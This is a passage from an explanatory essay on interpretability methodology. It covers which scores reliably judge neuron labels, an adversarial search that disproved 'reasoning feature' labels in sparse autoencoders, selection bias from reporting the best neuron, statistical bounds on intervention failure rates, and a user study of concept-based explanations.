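| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Activation coverage gives the overly broad label "animal" a perfect score, and detection accuracy does the same for "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only IoU ranks "pet" above all the other labels.

The researchers turned this into two checks. In the missing-labels check, they start from a neuron's correct concept and delete half of its positive annotations at random, which makes the label too narrow. In the extra-labels check, they add as many false annotations as there were true ones, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall both times. They ran the checks on real neurons from image and language models and on simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly, and a score passed if it fell for more than 90% of neurons throughout. Only 5 of 18 scores passed.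 These are some of the results for real neurons:

| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when there were extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation coverage | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| Detection accuracy | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |
| AUROC, as in INVERT and CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% | fails |
| Difference in average activation, as in CoSy | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails |
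| Correlation on top and random texts, as in the GPT-4 labels | 87.8% | 60.3% | fails |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |

The other two metrics that passed are cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is similar to AUROC but suited to rare concepts. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng advise some caution with cosine similarity, because adding the same constant to all of a neuron's activations makes the score unreliable.

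Rare concepts cause most of the failures. Suppose 10 of 10,000 pictures contain a concept and the neuron fires on exactly those 10. Deleting five of the annotations lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.5, but accuracy only falls to 0.9995 and AUROC to 0.99975, because the five mislabelled pictures are averaged with nearly 10,000 others.

A search that leaves "OR river" out of neuron 483's formula makes it too narrow, and one that leaves out "AND NOT blue" makes it too broad. AUROC may not reveal that "OR river" is missing. Tests that use generated pictures, such as CoSy, have a similar weakness. Their control photographs may also contain the concept without being labelled, and the scores that tolerate these missing labels can't detect an explanation that is too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng suggest measuring detection accuracy on generated pictures and activation coverage on existing data, then combining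 the two as an F1 score.

Mu and Andreas's choice of IoU therefore holds up well. Correlation did even better in the test of whether scores could pick out the right label for neurons with a known concept, probably because IoU ignores how strongly a neuron fires. Correlation also works for formulas, if a formula counts as 1 where it is true and 0 where it is false. But passing both checks is only a minimum requirement for a score.

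### Trying to break a label

A good score on a random sample can miss failures that a deliberate search could find. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) search for such failures. Other researchers had called autoencoder features "reasoning features" because they were more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. These features might instead respond to words common in such solutions, such as "wait".

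In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features with the largest difference in activity. They found the words that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features by a statistically significant amount, depending on the combination, though the count includes small increases.

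For features that passed, a language model guessed what the feature detects and tried to prove the "reasoning" label wrong in two ways:

- It wrote text without any reasoning that should activate the feature. An attempt succeeded if the activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on real reasoning text.
- It reworded reasoning text that had activated the feature, keeping the meaning. An attempt succeeded if the activation fell below a twentieth of that maximum.

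The model had up to ten rounds and could stop early once it had three successes of each kind. None of the 248 features tested this way kept the label. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal phrases of textbook problems.

A few counterexamples don't show how often a label fails in ordinary use, and the standard for a "genuine" reasoning feature was strict. Anyone who adapts the method should also run it on a neuron whose label is certainly right, such as an output neuron for a known class, to check that it doesn't reject every label. Ma and colleagues also amplified three features and describe the effect on test scores as minimal or harmful. On a set of hard science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The first two drops are large and could reflect general damage to the model. Amplifying random features by the same amount would help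 to test this.

Formulas are easier to attack than a label such as "reasoning", because people can agree much more easily on whether a picture shows water that isn't blue. For neuron 483, the attacker would look for pictures of brown puddles, grey seas and glasses of water that leave the neuron off, and for lawns or polished floors that turn it on. Each part of the formula needs to be tested separately, since a formula can predict the neuron's response to water correctly but fail for rivers.

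### The best of many neurons

Researchers who test hundreds of neurons and report the one with the largest effect will usually overstate that effect. Suppose someone switches off each of a layer's 512 neurons in turn and counts how many of 100 pictures the model then answers differently. If the true rate is 20% for every neuron, the measured rates will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, and the highest will be about 32%.

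The bias remains when some neurons really are better. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement from picking the best as

(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the spread of the measured effects, h² is the share of their variance that is real, and κ depends on the number of candidates. For 512 candidates with normally distributed effects, κ is about 3.04. If the true rates also vary by 4 points around 20%, h² is 0.5 and σ is 5.7. The best neuron will then seem to change about 37 pictures in 100, but its true rate will be about 29.

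Even a single candidate produces the bias if people report it only when it seems to work. Suppose that an intervention makes a model 4 points worse and the measurement has a typical error of 4 points. About one trial in six will show an improvement by luck, and those apparent improvements will average 2 points.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, finds that the bias is largest when samples are small, measurements are noisy and candidates are nearly tied. Formulas with almost equal scores fit that description. In such cases, some statistical corrections make the winner look worse than it is. The simplest remedy is to test the chosen neuron once on fresh inputs and report how many neurons were considered.

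### What a clean record proves

Suppose an intervention has the predicted effect on all 300 test inputs. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the test puts the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, with no failures in n cases, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this calculation to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

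When some trials fail, the estimated range for the true failure rate has a lower limit as well as an upper one. Six failures in 100 trials are consistent with a true rate between about 3% and 12%, as calculated by the Wilson method, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes in its handbook of statistics. Reporting only "6%" would hide the possibility that the true rate is twice as high.

Both calculations assume that the trials are independent. Ten edits of each of 30 photographs make 300 test inputs, but if edits of the same photograph tend to succeed or fail together, the test provides closer to 30 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to about 10%.

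Neither figure applies to new kinds of input. If every test photograph shows water in daylight, 300 successes are no evidence that the intervention works on water at night. If 2% of the pictures the network later receives are night scenes and the intervention fails on all of them, the real failure rate is at least 2%, although the developer had good evidence that it was below 1%. A single average can also hide failures in known subgroups, such as the answer formats that affected steering, so each subgroup needs its own trials. The failure rate on random inputs is of little use if people search for inputs that defeat the intervention, as Ma and colleagues' language model searched for inputs that defeated labels.

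### For whom control is predictable

A developer who has measured an intervention on thousands of inputs can predict its effects from those records, even if nobody understands the formula. Someone predicting the effects from the formula alone, as Mu and Andreas hoped people could, must first identify which of its concepts appear in the image.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The explanations were weighted sums of concepts that explain a network's scene predictions, rather than formulas for neurons. Each person saw ten pictures with explanations for four possible scenes. People in three groups marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were in the picture, and the scene with the highest resulting score counted as that person's prediction of the network's answer. A fourth group saw ten example pictures per scene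 instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so both kinds of explanation helped, but concepts had almost no advantage over examples. If the four groups were about equal in size, the uncertainty in the difference between 64.8% and 60.0% is about 7 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

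The choice of pictures also favoured the concept explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only pictures for which the explanation gives the network's answer when every concept is marked correctly. Participants could therefore have scored 100%, but they scored about 64% because they missed concepts or marked ones that weren't there. The researchers recommend using no more than 32 concepts. When participants were shown explanations of different lengths and the accuracy of each, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64.

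A formula with three concepts is shorter than any of these explanations, so people would probably apply it with fewer mistakes. But predicting an intervention's effect is harder than predicting an answer, because the reader also has to know how the neuron affects the output. No participant in the study had to predict the effect of an intervention. The protocol could also test this by giving the formula to one group but not another, then having both predict the effects of the same interventions on new pictures. If the group with the formula does no better, the formula isn't what makes the control predictable.

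Software could apply the formula instead, using a segmentation model to mark the water, the river and the blue in each picture and flag the cases where switching off the neuron should matter. That would make control predictable for whoever runs the software, as long as the segmentation model doesn't make too many mistakes.
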